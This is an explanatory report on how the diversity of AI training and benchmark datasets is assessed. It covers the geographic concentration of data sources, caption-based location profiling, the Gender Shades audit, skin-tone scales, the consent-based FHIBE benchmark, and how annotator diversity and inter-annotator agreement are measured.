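| Languages | 502 | 260 | Not counted |
| Countries where the makers are based | 60 | 29 | 23 |
| Share of tokens or hours from North American and European makers | 93% | 61% | 60% |
| Gini coefficient for makers' countries | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

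The datasets drew on 798 sources, but a few of them supplied much of the material. YouTube supplied nearly a million hours each of speech and video, and no other source supplied more than 100,000 hours of either. Speech datasets relied mostly on telephone calls, audiobooks and recruited speakers until internet video overtook them in 2018. The text figures cover only datasets for adapting a language model after its initial training, for example to follow instructions, and exclude the much larger web crawls used in the initial training.

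A maker's country is where the organisation that released the dataset has its headquarters, which may not be where the data came from. Asian organisations account for 39% of the speech hours, but this figure does not show where the speakers live, because most of it comes from one dataset, YODAS, whose recordings were taken from YouTube. African and South American organisations account for less than 0.2% of the tokens or hours in each medium.

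The numbers of languages and countries have grown since 2013, but the Gini coefficients have mostly not changed significantly. Longpre and colleagues call the growth in countries "an illusion of progress". That judgement may be too harsh, depending on how they calculated the coefficient. Suppose two countries have made 50 datasets each, and a third then makes its first. If the calculation leaves out countries with no datasets, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.32, which looks like a loss of balance, even though the effective number of countries rises from 2 to 2.10.

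### Many datasets, one source

Derived datasets can make one source look like many. Suppose the road-sign company combines four collections of equal size, and three of them took their pictures from Flickr. The company has four named sources, but three-quarters of its pictures come from Flickr, so the effective number of original sources is 1.75. Some pictures may also appear more than once.

This happens with large public collections too. Re-LAION, DataComp and COYO-700M, three sets of captioned web pictures, all derive from Common Crawl. Basu and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 most common countries were the same in Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and a third collection, CC12M. A shared crawl can't fully explain this geographic similarity, because Google gathered CC12M with its own crawlers.

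For synthetic data, the original source is the model that generated it. Longpre and colleagues found that 15.0% of the synthetic text datasets came from an unspecified version of ChatGPT and 14.4% from GPT-4. Datasets published by ten universities could therefore all contain the output of one model.

Researchers may also use a narrow range of datasets even when many are available. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, using June 2021 data from Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue of papers and the datasets they used. They credited each dataset to the institution of the last author on the paper that introduced it. Datasets from twelve institutions, mostly Western, accounted for more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses. Use also became more concentrated within individual research tasks between 2015 and 2020, when the median Gini coefficient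 reached 0.60.

Many of these datasets were borrowed from other tasks, though language researchers borrowed much less than computer-vision researchers. In at least half of computer-vision tasks, 71.9% or more of dataset use involved data made for a different task. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation tested their models on data made for that task.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is useful, because researchers can compare models only if they test them on the same data. Large collections are also expensive to build. But when a whole field uses a few benchmarks, a gap in one benchmark affects a large share of the field's results.

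### Finding out where an instance came from

Auditors have four main indicators of place.

| Indicator | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tag, or the location field on a photo site | Where the camera was, sometimes to within metres | Pictures whose owners did not record or share a location |
| Recruitment of photographers or contributors | The country where the curator found people | Places where the curator found nobody |
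| Country-code domain, such as .uk or .jp | The country that the website's address belongs to | Sites under .com, and foreign pictures on national sites |
| Place names in captions | The place the writer mentioned | Captions that mention no place |

Location data can be very incomplete. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, combined web-address data with clues in the surrounding text but could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images. They warned that this subset might not be typical of the rest.

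Country-code domains are weaker evidence. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) treats them as clues that do not directly identify where content originated or where its contributors were. A .uk travel site may show mostly Kenyan beaches, and technology companies worldwide use .ai, which belongs to Anguilla.

Recruiting contributors gives the most dependable location labels, because the curator knows where each person worked. It can also reach places that web scraping cannot. For Dollar Street, photographers visited homes and recorded each household's country and income. *The Dollar Street Dataset* describes 38,479 pictures, including some from homes with no internet access and incomes as low as $26.99 a month.

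The workers a curator can recruit limit how diverse a dataset can be. The Broad Twitter Corpus, a collection of English-language tweets, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. According to Zhao and colleagues, its makers explained that they "were constrained by the number of local crowd workers". They left out English-speaking countries such as Botswana and Singapore, so the corpus includes no country in Africa or Asia. It is more varied than a collection of American tweets, but it covers only the English-speaking countries where its makers could find enough workers. All its text comes from Twitter, so any claim that its sources are diverse can refer only to place.

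Three of the four indicators usually identify only the country. Zhao and colleagues object that the country labels in SA-1B, Meta's collection of photographs, overlook differences within a country and can encourage stereotypes. A hundred pictures of central Nairobi and a hundred from all over Kenya would get the same label. GPS tags can distinguish the two sets, but they don't show whether a household is rich or poor.

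Place and wealth are also hard to separate. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts Dollar Street pictures by region and income. Of the African pictures, 55% came from low-income homes and 7% from high-income ones. None of the European pictures came from low-income homes, and half came from high-income ones. Comparing Africa with Europe in this dataset also means comparing poorer homes with richer ones.

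### Profiling a dataset from its captions

Captions are often the only evidence of place in a web-scraped collection. Basu and colleagues used them to estimate which countries appear in Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. For each of their 20 common things, they took up to a million captions per dataset that contained the word. They then processed the captions in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out any place names.
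2. A program looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of places and their countries.
3. The language model chose a country, using the caption and these matches. This helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts.
4. A classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing named, such as a portrait captioned with the word "house".

The method did well in tests on hand-labelled web captions and on sentences about poorer countries. In a third test, Basu and colleagues inserted the names of about 57,000 towns and cities worldwide into captions. The method found 91% of the countries it should have found, and 97% of its answers were right. Simple text matching found 80%, but only 24% of its answers were right.

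They also tried five programs that guess the country from the picture alone. The best was right in 77% of its answers, and in 97% when it was also given the caption.

Among captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% across the three datasets. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION2B-en, 15 countries accounted for 77.2%. Countries with larger economies appeared more often, as Nayeem and Rafiei also found.

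The language of the captions has a large effect on the measured share of each region. South America's share was 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions. Nayeem and Rafiei found a similar effect in WIT, a collection of Wikipedia pictures, where the American share was 20.0% in English captions but 8.5% in a mix of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. An audit of English captions alone can therefore make a multilingual collection look more American than it is.

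More than half of the captions named no place. In Re-LAION2B-en, for example, the proportion without a place was 16.8% for hotels and 84.8% for living rooms. If about 57% of captions name no place, the three leading countries could account for between 21% and 78% of all the pictures. The true figure is probably not at either extreme, but captions that name places may differ from the rest. An estate agent, for instance, is more likely to mention the town than someone posting a picture of a new oven.

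The method used to identify places in captions can also affect the results. Nayeem and Rafiei matched captions against a fixed list of countries, nationalities, capitals and selected cities. In CC12M, they found Iceland most common at 10.24%, followed by the United States at 9.99%. Basu and colleagues, who looked only at captions mentioning any of 20 things, found the United States and the United Kingdom most common in the same dataset. The samples differ, but matching errors could also contribute to the different results. For example, a list that includes nationalities could assign a "Japanese maple" in Oregon to Japan. Reading a sample of the captions behind a surprising result like Iceland's would help show whether it came from such errors.

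### What geographic gaps do to models

Shankar and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They also asked workers in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A model trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures as chain mail, a kind of armour. The workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the test may have missed the pictures that such classifiers are worst at labelling.

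*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six image-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on an earlier version of Dollar Street with 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's first five guesses matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso. Several systems identified a bar of soap in Nepal as food.

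Scarce training data probably explains only part of this gap. DeVries and colleagues also found an effect of income within India, so country was not the only factor. Some labels describe what an object is for, not what it looks like. In poorer homes, for instance, "refrigerator" can mean a pot used to keep things cool. A system that answered "pot" would be marked wrong even though it had correctly identified the object in the picture.

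More varied training data can help. Pouget and colleagues provide good evidence of this because they compared English-only with worldwide training while keeping the amount of data constant. IEEE Spectrum also reports that training on Dollar Street raised the accuracy of ResNet, a widely used image-recognition network, by more than 50%.

Better models don't necessarily close the gap between income groups. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well image models will do on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models it rated highest did better for every income group, but gained more percentage points of accuracy for richer homes.

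The size of a gap also depends on which objects a benchmark includes. *GeoDE* (2023), a set of object pictures from six world regions, focuses on objects likely to look different across regions, such as stoves and footstools. It excludes animals not found everywhere, such as camels, and combines churches, mosques and temples into one class. A test built this way exposes regional failures well, but it may overstate how often they occur with ordinary objects.

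Recent tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often examine cultural knowledge instead of household objects. *NormViz* (2026) tested whether 21 such models recognised social norms in pictures from 16 countries. Most models did worse on countries in the Global South and outside the West, although relatively few had trouble with Brazil, Argentina and Egypt. Larger models were only slightly better overall.

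*ValueGround* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini on the values common in 13 countries, and Brazil was among the harder countries. A country's difficulty therefore depends on the test's questions as well as the models.

A model's accuracy on questions about a country can also depend on who made the model. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba correctly answered 95.26% of the picture questions about China and 67.38% of those about Algeria. Two American models scored slightly higher on the United States than on China.

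Performance gaps between richer and poorer regions can be small when questions are about geographic facts. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested nine language models with text questions. In one setting, eight of them did better on high-income regions than on low-income ones, by at most 5.8 percentage points. When the models had to retrieve facts from a database, four did better on high-income regions and five on low-income ones.

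*MInfoVisQA* (2026) tests newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but compares languages instead of places. Its results show that models with similar averages can perform very differently in a particular language. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both averaged about 80.4% across languages, but in Telugu, a major language of southern India, Gemini scored 77.3% and Kimi 64.1%.

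## How is the diversity of the people shown or described assessed?

To assess subject diversity, an auditor counts the people in a dataset by attributes such as age, gender, skin tone and nationality. The labels for these attributes can come from the people themselves, an annotator's judgement or a model's prediction. The same person may get a different label from each method, because the methods measure different things.

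### Who chooses the labels

Self-reported data show how people describe themselves on a particular form. For *ILSH* (2023), a dataset of detailed head images, researchers invited people of different ages and genders but had to rely on volunteers. Of the 52 participants, 67% were men and 71% were in their twenties. The ethnic categories also overlapped, with 37% of participants recorded as White and 11% as European.

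An annotator's judgement reflects how a person looks to someone else. For *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), researchers looked up the perceived gender of celebrities on Wikipedia and similar pages, and eight students voted on each person's skin type. *PrivMark* (2026), which proposes a way to stop models revealing personal attributes in photographs, states that its labels record what an annotator thought a picture made visible, not how the person identifies.

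*MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to sort about 94,000 faces into three age brackets, six ethnic groups and two genders. It defined gender as gender assigned at birth, which a photograph cannot show. A model's prediction measures how closely a picture resembles those the model has learned to associate with a label.

An audit that relies on a model's predictions can also inherit the model's errors. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, compared people's own pronouns with those predicted by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP often misgendered people whose hairstyles were unexpected for their pronouns, such as someone with long hair who uses "he", so an auditor who used CLIP to count women would misclassify some people because of their hair.

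Whether self-reported or perceived race is the better measure depends on the question. Suppose a woman identifies as Black but most annotators see her as White. Self-report is the right evidence for whether a dataset includes people who identify as Black. Perceived race may be more useful for testing whether a system treats people differently because of how they look, since the system's only input is the picture.

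All three methods usually sort people into categories. Zhao and colleagues warn that this can lead to reification, which means treating an abstract idea as a concrete thing. Offering only "male" and "female" reinforces the idea that gender is binary, and a list of races can make social groups look like natural ones. The number of groups also varies between datasets. *About Face* (2021) points out that DiveFace, a face dataset meant to reduce discrimination, has only three ethnic groups. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) uses FairFace, which has seven.

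The main argument for categorising people is that nobody can find out which groups a system fails without recording who belongs to them. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) adds sensitive attributes to an existing collection of faces for this reason. This is a good reason to use categories in a test, but it doesn't make any particular list correct. Curators can reduce the problem by explaining where their categories came from and letting people choose several or write their own.

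Researchers can also avoid categories by asking people how similar faces look, as in *A View From Somewhere* (2023). These judgements can show how varied a set of faces is, but not which social group a model works poorly for.

### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed gender from a face. Before testing them, they examined two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. The first, a US government benchmark of 500 people, included about 22 darker-skinned women.

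Gender Shades introduced a new benchmark made from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, who were public figures with freely licensed photographs. They came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries were chosen because their parliaments had many women and their populations were mostly at either the darker or the lighter end of the range of skin tones. Three annotators labelled skin type and gender, using names, titles and appearance to decide gender. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin type.

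The table gives the percentage of each group that each system misclassified.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

The overall error rates did not show how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the people in the benchmark but accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors. Testing gender and skin type separately would also have understated the disparity. IBM's system, for example, misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people.

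Skin type largely coincided with country, so differences between the countries' photographs could have caused some of the errors. All the Rwandan and Senegalese members had darker skin, while 96.9% of the Europeans had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore examined South Africa separately, because its portraits were consistent and included both groups. The pattern remained, and Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence that photo quality does not fully explain the errors, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin tone itself may not be the cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

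By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women on the same benchmark had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that naming companies publicly encouraged them to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier performance. The improvements applied only to guessing gender. A later US government study of 189 algorithms found that systems for matching two photographs wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm.

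IBM also responded by building a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs with Creative Commons licences. These licences let other people reuse a photographer's work, but they don't show that the people in the pictures agreed to their use in face recognition, and IBM did not get their consent. Critics of such collections can still support diversity as a goal, because curators can recruit people who agree to take part or generate pictures of people who do not exist.

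### Measuring skin tone

Buolamwini and Gebru labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people in the same category can have very different skin tones. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White, so it describes darker skin only coarsely.

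The Monk scale has ten shades and distinguishes darker tones more finely than the Fitzpatrick scale. Some curators use it instead of Fitzpatrick, and a few use both. The two scales run mainly from light to dark, so neither separates redder from yellower skin of the same lightness.

A program can measure that difference from a picture's colours. One common system records lightness, redness and yellowness, and calculates hue as

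hue angle = arctan(yellowness ÷ redness).

Suppose two faces both have a lightness of 60. One scores 15 for both redness and yellowness, so its hue angle is 45°. The other scores 10 for redness and 20 for yellowness, so its hue angle is about 63°. A scale based on lightness alone would rate them the same.

Lighting can make a program's measurement of a person's skin colour unreliable, even though the program gives the same result every time it measures the same file. A warm lamp can make the same face look yellower, and a shadow can make it look darker. In the parliamentary benchmark, for example, all the Swedish portraits had a shadow on the face.

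Human judgements of skin type vary too. Buolamwini and Gebru combined types I–III as "lighter" and IV–VI as "darker", partly because someone working from a photograph can easily misjudge the type by one. With this grouping, a disagreement between I and II doesn't affect the label, but one between III and IV still does. Choosing countries whose populations tend towards opposite ends of the scale helped because it left fewer people near that boundary.

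A scale with more shades also gives annotators more chances to differ. Exact agreement would probably be lower on ten shades than on six even if people judged equally well, so a fair comparison should account for how far apart the answers are. Xiang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on reliability from having several companies label the same pictures. Agreement on attributes such as hair type and pose was above 80% within a company but only about 70% between companies. Agreement on outlines of bodies and faces was above 90%.

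### When balanced attributes leave empty groups

A dataset can be balanced on every attribute separately and still leave out whole groups. Suppose the road-sign company tests a pedestrian-detection system on 50 darker-skinned women and 50 lighter-skinned men. Half the people are women and half have darker skin, but the dataset has no darker-skinned men or lighter-skinned women. If the system does worse on the women, the company cannot tell whether gender or skin tone is responsible. Publishing the count for each combination of gender and skin tone would show which groups are missing.

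The number of possible groups is the product of the number of categories for each attribute. Two genders and two skin tones make four groups. Adding three age brackets makes 12, and adding five regions of ancestry makes 60. FairFace has two genders, seven races and nine age brackets, or 126 possible groups. *Test-Time Collective Action* reduces this to 14 or 18 by combining gender with either race or age.

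Dividing a dataset into more groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes a model's accuracy for each group harder to estimate. If a model is right on eight of nine pictures from a group, its true accuracy for that group could plausibly be from about 57% to 98%. With 800 correct out of 900, the range would be about 87% to 91%. Several pictures of the same person add less certainty than pictures of different people, because a model that fails on one may fail on the others for the same reason.

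*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that common fairness measures often flag random variation in small groups and miss real gaps in larger ones. It proposes a test that adapts to group size and reports the smallest gap it could detect. If the test finds no gap, the model may still have gaps smaller than that. An auditor can combine small groups to get a clearer result, but this may hide a problem in one of them.

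### The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to test models on photographs of people who had agreed to this use. They argue that without such a dataset, developers have to use datasets with legal or ethical problems, use very limited ones, or not check for bias at all. FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and areas.

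Every person shown signed a consent form that described the planned uses and the risks, including deepfakes. The median payment was 12 times the applicable minimum wage. People can withdraw at any time and keep the money. Sony then removes their pictures, tells users to delete the old version and tries to find similar replacements. Withdrawal cannot undo research or software that others have already produced with the data.

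Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because pronouns are usually less private. It also asked for ancestry instead of race. People could choose several ancestries or write their own answers. They reported both their natural skin tone and how it appeared in each picture. Annotators added only things they could judge from the photograph, such as the outline of the body and the position of the head.

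Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, call the dataset "demographically balanced" but report that it missed its target of a roughly even spread over 50 groups. It has too few older people and too many with African or Asian ancestry. Africa accounts for 44.7% of the pictures and Europe for 4.4%. Only 0.3% come from low-income countries. Residents of mainland China and four American states could not take part, and all participants had to pass an English test.

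Dividing FHIBE by pronouns, age and skin tone gives 92 groups with a median of 42 pictures each. Adding 20 subregions of ancestry raises the number of groups to 1,234 but lowers the median to nine pictures. Xiang and colleagues therefore compared only groups with at least ten people when they looked for the largest gaps.

The team collected 28,703 pictures for about $308,500 and rejected nearly two-thirds of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000, so each published picture cost about $74, not counting the work of 25 staff.

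The team removed 3,848 of the pictures because the sender might not have been the person shown. These pictures were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin. The companies that recruited participants had offered more money for hard-to-find groups, including older people, which may have encouraged fraud. A further check of 400 randomly chosen people found pictures of 14 of them online, and the team removed them. At the same rate, about 57 of the other 1,617 people would also have pictures online, though this wouldn't prove that they had not consented.

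Consent can also reduce visual variety. FHIBE's Vendi Score, which is higher for more varied images, was 69.6. Two earlier datasets collected with consent scored 28.7 and 41.9, while three collected without it scored between 86.2 and 151.2. People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the picture. Many models did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, so a good result on it may overstate how well a model performs elsewhere.

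Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and locating parts of the body. Models more often did best on younger people, people with lighter skin and those with Asian ancestry, and worst on older people, people with darker skin and those with African ancestry. There were many exceptions, and results varied between models. For example, one face detector did best on a group of women with Asian ancestry, while another did best on a group of women with African ancestry.

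The detailed labels helped explain some of these gaps. One face detector did worse on men partly because bald heads were harder to detect. Models that divide a face into parts did worse on older people largely because of grey or white facial hair. A developer could use findings like these to fix a specific weakness without collecting more pictures of a whole demographic group.

Pose labels also helped to explain a contradiction between benchmarks. Models that detect people did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in FACET, an earlier dataset. For one model, the difference in FHIBE disappeared in pictures where most of the body was visible. Pose, rather than skin tone, probably caused much of the difference.

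Xiang and colleagues also found larger gaps when they combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone. This suggests that skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry, but dividing people into more groups also tends to widen the gap between the best and worst group by chance. The minimum group size and strict statistical tests reduce this problem but don't remove it.

They also tested two older general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP was more likely to link people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes. When asked what crime the person in a picture had committed, which no picture could show, BLIP-2 gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and people with darker skin.

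A dataset detailed enough for this kind of analysis can also expose the people in it. Some of FHIBE's 1,234 groups have only one picture, so a rare combination of attributes could help someone identify the person. Sony withholds individual records of disability, pregnancy, height, weight and country of residence, so outside researchers cannot use FHIBE to test whether a model works worse for disabled people. Sony's terms forbid attempts to identify people. They also forbid predicting gender and testing tools that sort people by biometric traits, which appears to rule out repeating Buolamwini and Gebru's audit with FHIBE.

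### Benchmarks from 2026

Some newer benchmarks still rely on labels from older datasets. *FairLens* (2026) tests vision-language models using 1,505 faces and the age, gender and race labels of UTKFace, a dataset from 2017. Some *FairLens* questions ask for a trait or role that nobody could reliably infer from a face, so the correct answer is "Cannot tell". Researchers can use the labels to check whether models answer differently for different groups, but not whether the labels match how the people pictured identify.

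Other researchers use synthetic people. *Melange* (2026) has 126,400 generated pictures in 12,640 scenarios covering seven demographic categories. When the tested models gave a biased answer, it matched a human stereotype about three-quarters of the time. *MIBE* (2026) tests programs that put several specific people into one picture. It also uses synthetic identities, to avoid taking personal photographs from the web. Its researchers labelled the demographic attributes "as depicted".

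Synthetic people greatly reduce the problems of consent and privacy, and a curator can create the same number for every group. But they have no identity to report, so their labels describe only what they seem to be in a picture. If the generator draws every older woman with grey hair and glasses, the dataset can be balanced by age and gender and still show a stereotype. Xiang and colleagues also object that synthetic pictures miss details of real situations.

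### People in text

Text often contains no direct evidence of a person's appearance, so auditors rely on names, pronouns and explicit statements. Names are weak evidence of gender or nationality, because many are used by both men and women or are common in several countries.

The invented biographies in SynthBio avoid this problem because their creators choose each fictional person's gender and nationality. Curators can therefore balance both attributes without guessing or exposing anyone's private information. An auditor should still check that each biography matches its labels, such as by looking for biographies that refer to a woman as "he". Balanced biographies, like balanced pictures, can also repeat stereotypes, for example if all the women are dancers and all the men are engineers.

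Social class is harder to label and appears less often in datasets. In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) labelled 95,000 lines of film dialogue by the speaker's class, ethnicity and regional variety of language. They found that the performance of systems for predicting text, recognising speech and correcting grammar differed significantly with all three attributes. An audit limited to age and gender would have missed these differences. But the labels describe fictional characters, with scripted words and accents performed by actors. Testing the systems on recordings of people who had reported their own backgrounds would show whether the same differences appear with ordinary speech.

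## How is the diversity of annotators assessed?

Auditors assess annotator diversity by checking who labelled a dataset, how the curator recruited them and what happened when they disagreed. A varied group of annotators adds little to a dataset's diversity if the curator publishes only the majority's answer.

An annotator's background matters most when the label is a judgement, such as whether a joke about women drivers is offensive, whether a chatbot's reply is safe or which of two replies is better. These questions have no correct answer, and people's responses depend partly on their experience. Counting the cars in a street photograph does have a correct answer. Two people may get different totals because one overlooked a car behind a lorry, but their age or politics has little to do with it.

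*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, reports that people from the community concerned labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. It also reports that demographics did not consistently explain differences in less social tasks, such as rating how similar two words are or whether one sentence follows from another. The subject of the text matters too. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) cites a study in which American and Indian annotators differed over whether one sentence followed from another when the sentences concerned culture.

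### Recruiting a varied panel

Bajer, the clearer of the two datasets that Zhao and colleagues list under annotator diversity, contains 27,900 Danish posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski, who made the dataset and describe it in *Annotating Online Misogyny* (2021), sought annotators who differed in gender, age, occupation and regional dialect, and employed them full time with standard benefits. Seven people labelled the posts, and an eighth, with a background in ethnography, led their discussions. Six of the eight were women and two were men. Five were under 30. Five were Danish, one was Persian, one was Arab and one was Polish.

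The annotators first labelled about 150 posts each and compared their answers. Two or three of them then labelled each post, and the group discussed disagreements at weekly meetings. After about 7,000 posts they worked independently, and only 15% of posts went to two people. Most posts in the finished dataset therefore probably have one person's label, so the labels on any single post reflect less diversity than the whole panel has.

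Discussion between annotators can correct a misunderstanding, such as a missed joke, but it can also lead those in the minority to abandon their view. Zeinert and colleagues found that debate clarified the categories and improved the guidelines. They acknowledge that seven people cannot cover as wide a range of backgrounds as a large online workforce.

Other sexism datasets have used different kinds of annotators. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) used 19 annotators, all women. Of the 12 who answered a background survey, seven had personally been targets of online sexism. Such a panel may be preferable, despite its lack of gender diversity, if the labels are meant to reflect the views of the people affected. *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (2026) used two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, as its annotators. Even complete agreement between the models would not show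 how Polish women and men would judge the comments.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of labels that match, but two people who guess will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss's kappa both correct for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

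Cohen's kappa measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose they label 100 posts. They agree that 20 are abusive and 60 are acceptable, and they disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling a different 10 abusive. They therefore agree on 80% of the posts. Each uses "abusive" 30% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it for 9% of posts (0.3 × 0.3) and both choose "acceptable" for 49% (0.7 × 0.7), a total of 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

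Fleiss's kappa works for larger panels. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an instance, averaged over all instances. Chance agreement is calculated by squaring each label's share of the whole dataset and adding up the results. Different people can label different instances, but every instance needs the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic on the same scale, allows for missing labels.

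Rare labels can make kappa very low. If the two annotators had both called only 2 posts abusive and 78 acceptable, with the same 20 disagreements, they would still have agreed on 80% of posts, but kappa would be 0.05. This affects Bajer, where only 7% of posts are misogynistic. Its Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a post was abusive and 0.54 for whether it was misogynistic. Those figures can't be compared directly with the kappa of a dataset in which half the posts are misogynistic.

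### Why agreement can conflict with diversity

Suppose ten annotators judge a chatbot reply. All seven from one group label it "safe", and all three from another label it "unsafe". Of the 45 possible pairs of annotators, 21 agree on "safe" and three agree on "unsafe", so 53% of pairs agree. A majority vote labels the reply safe and discards the three dissenting answers.

The curator then recruits a more balanced panel, with five people from each group. Now 20 of the 45 pairs agree, or 44%, and the vote is tied. Ten people from the first group would have agreed perfectly. Nobody was careless and each group's view stayed the same, so agreement fell only because the mix of people changed. A curator who treats high agreement as proof of quality therefore has a reason to recruit similar people.

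Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend agreement statistics for tasks where the goal is a single objective label, and warn that they may be unsuitable when the goal is a range of perspectives. A curator can also calculate agreement within each group. In the example, it is 100% in both groups, so all the disagreement is between the groups.

Low agreement is not evidence of diversity either, since unclear instructions and carelessness also cause it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If those contradictions were random, two people with identical views would disagree about as often. To distinguish group differences from this noise, the curator needs to keep each person's answers and some record of their background.

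### Datasets that keep individual ratings

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that linked ratings to both demographics and a country or region. The table describes three of these, along with DICES-350, whose raters were all in the United States.

| Dataset | What people judged | Number of people | Ratings per instance | Background recorded |
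|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 104 after quality checks | Gender, ethnicity, age group |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 173, before quality checks | 60–70 | Gender, ethnicity, age, education, country (US or India) |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of text | About 4,300 | About 30 | Gender, age, socio-economic status, country |
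| PRISM | Replies in their own chatbot conversations | 1,500 | 1 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, marital status, country, stated values |

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, planned DICES-350 around 12 equal-sized groups of annotators, one for each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every annotator rated all 350 conversations, so comparisons between groups use the same material. The researchers then removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. These checks are reasonable, though someone who marks everything safe could be very tolerant rather than careless. The remaining pool was uneven by age, with 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

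Aroyo and colleagues also found that the choice of statistic affects which group appears to agree most. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a chance-corrected measure, while White raters had the highest share choosing their group's most popular answer.

PRISM covers far more countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 8,011 conversations between participants and language models, and links every score to a detailed participant profile. Participants also wrote about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they came from 75 countries, and the British and American samples of 300 people matched census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The other 73 countries had, on average, fewer than 20 participants each, and all participants spoke English.

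PRISM provides limited evidence about disagreement because each person rated replies in their own conversation, and nobody else rated the same material. If Kenyan participants gave lower scores than British ones, they might have been stricter or asked harder questions.

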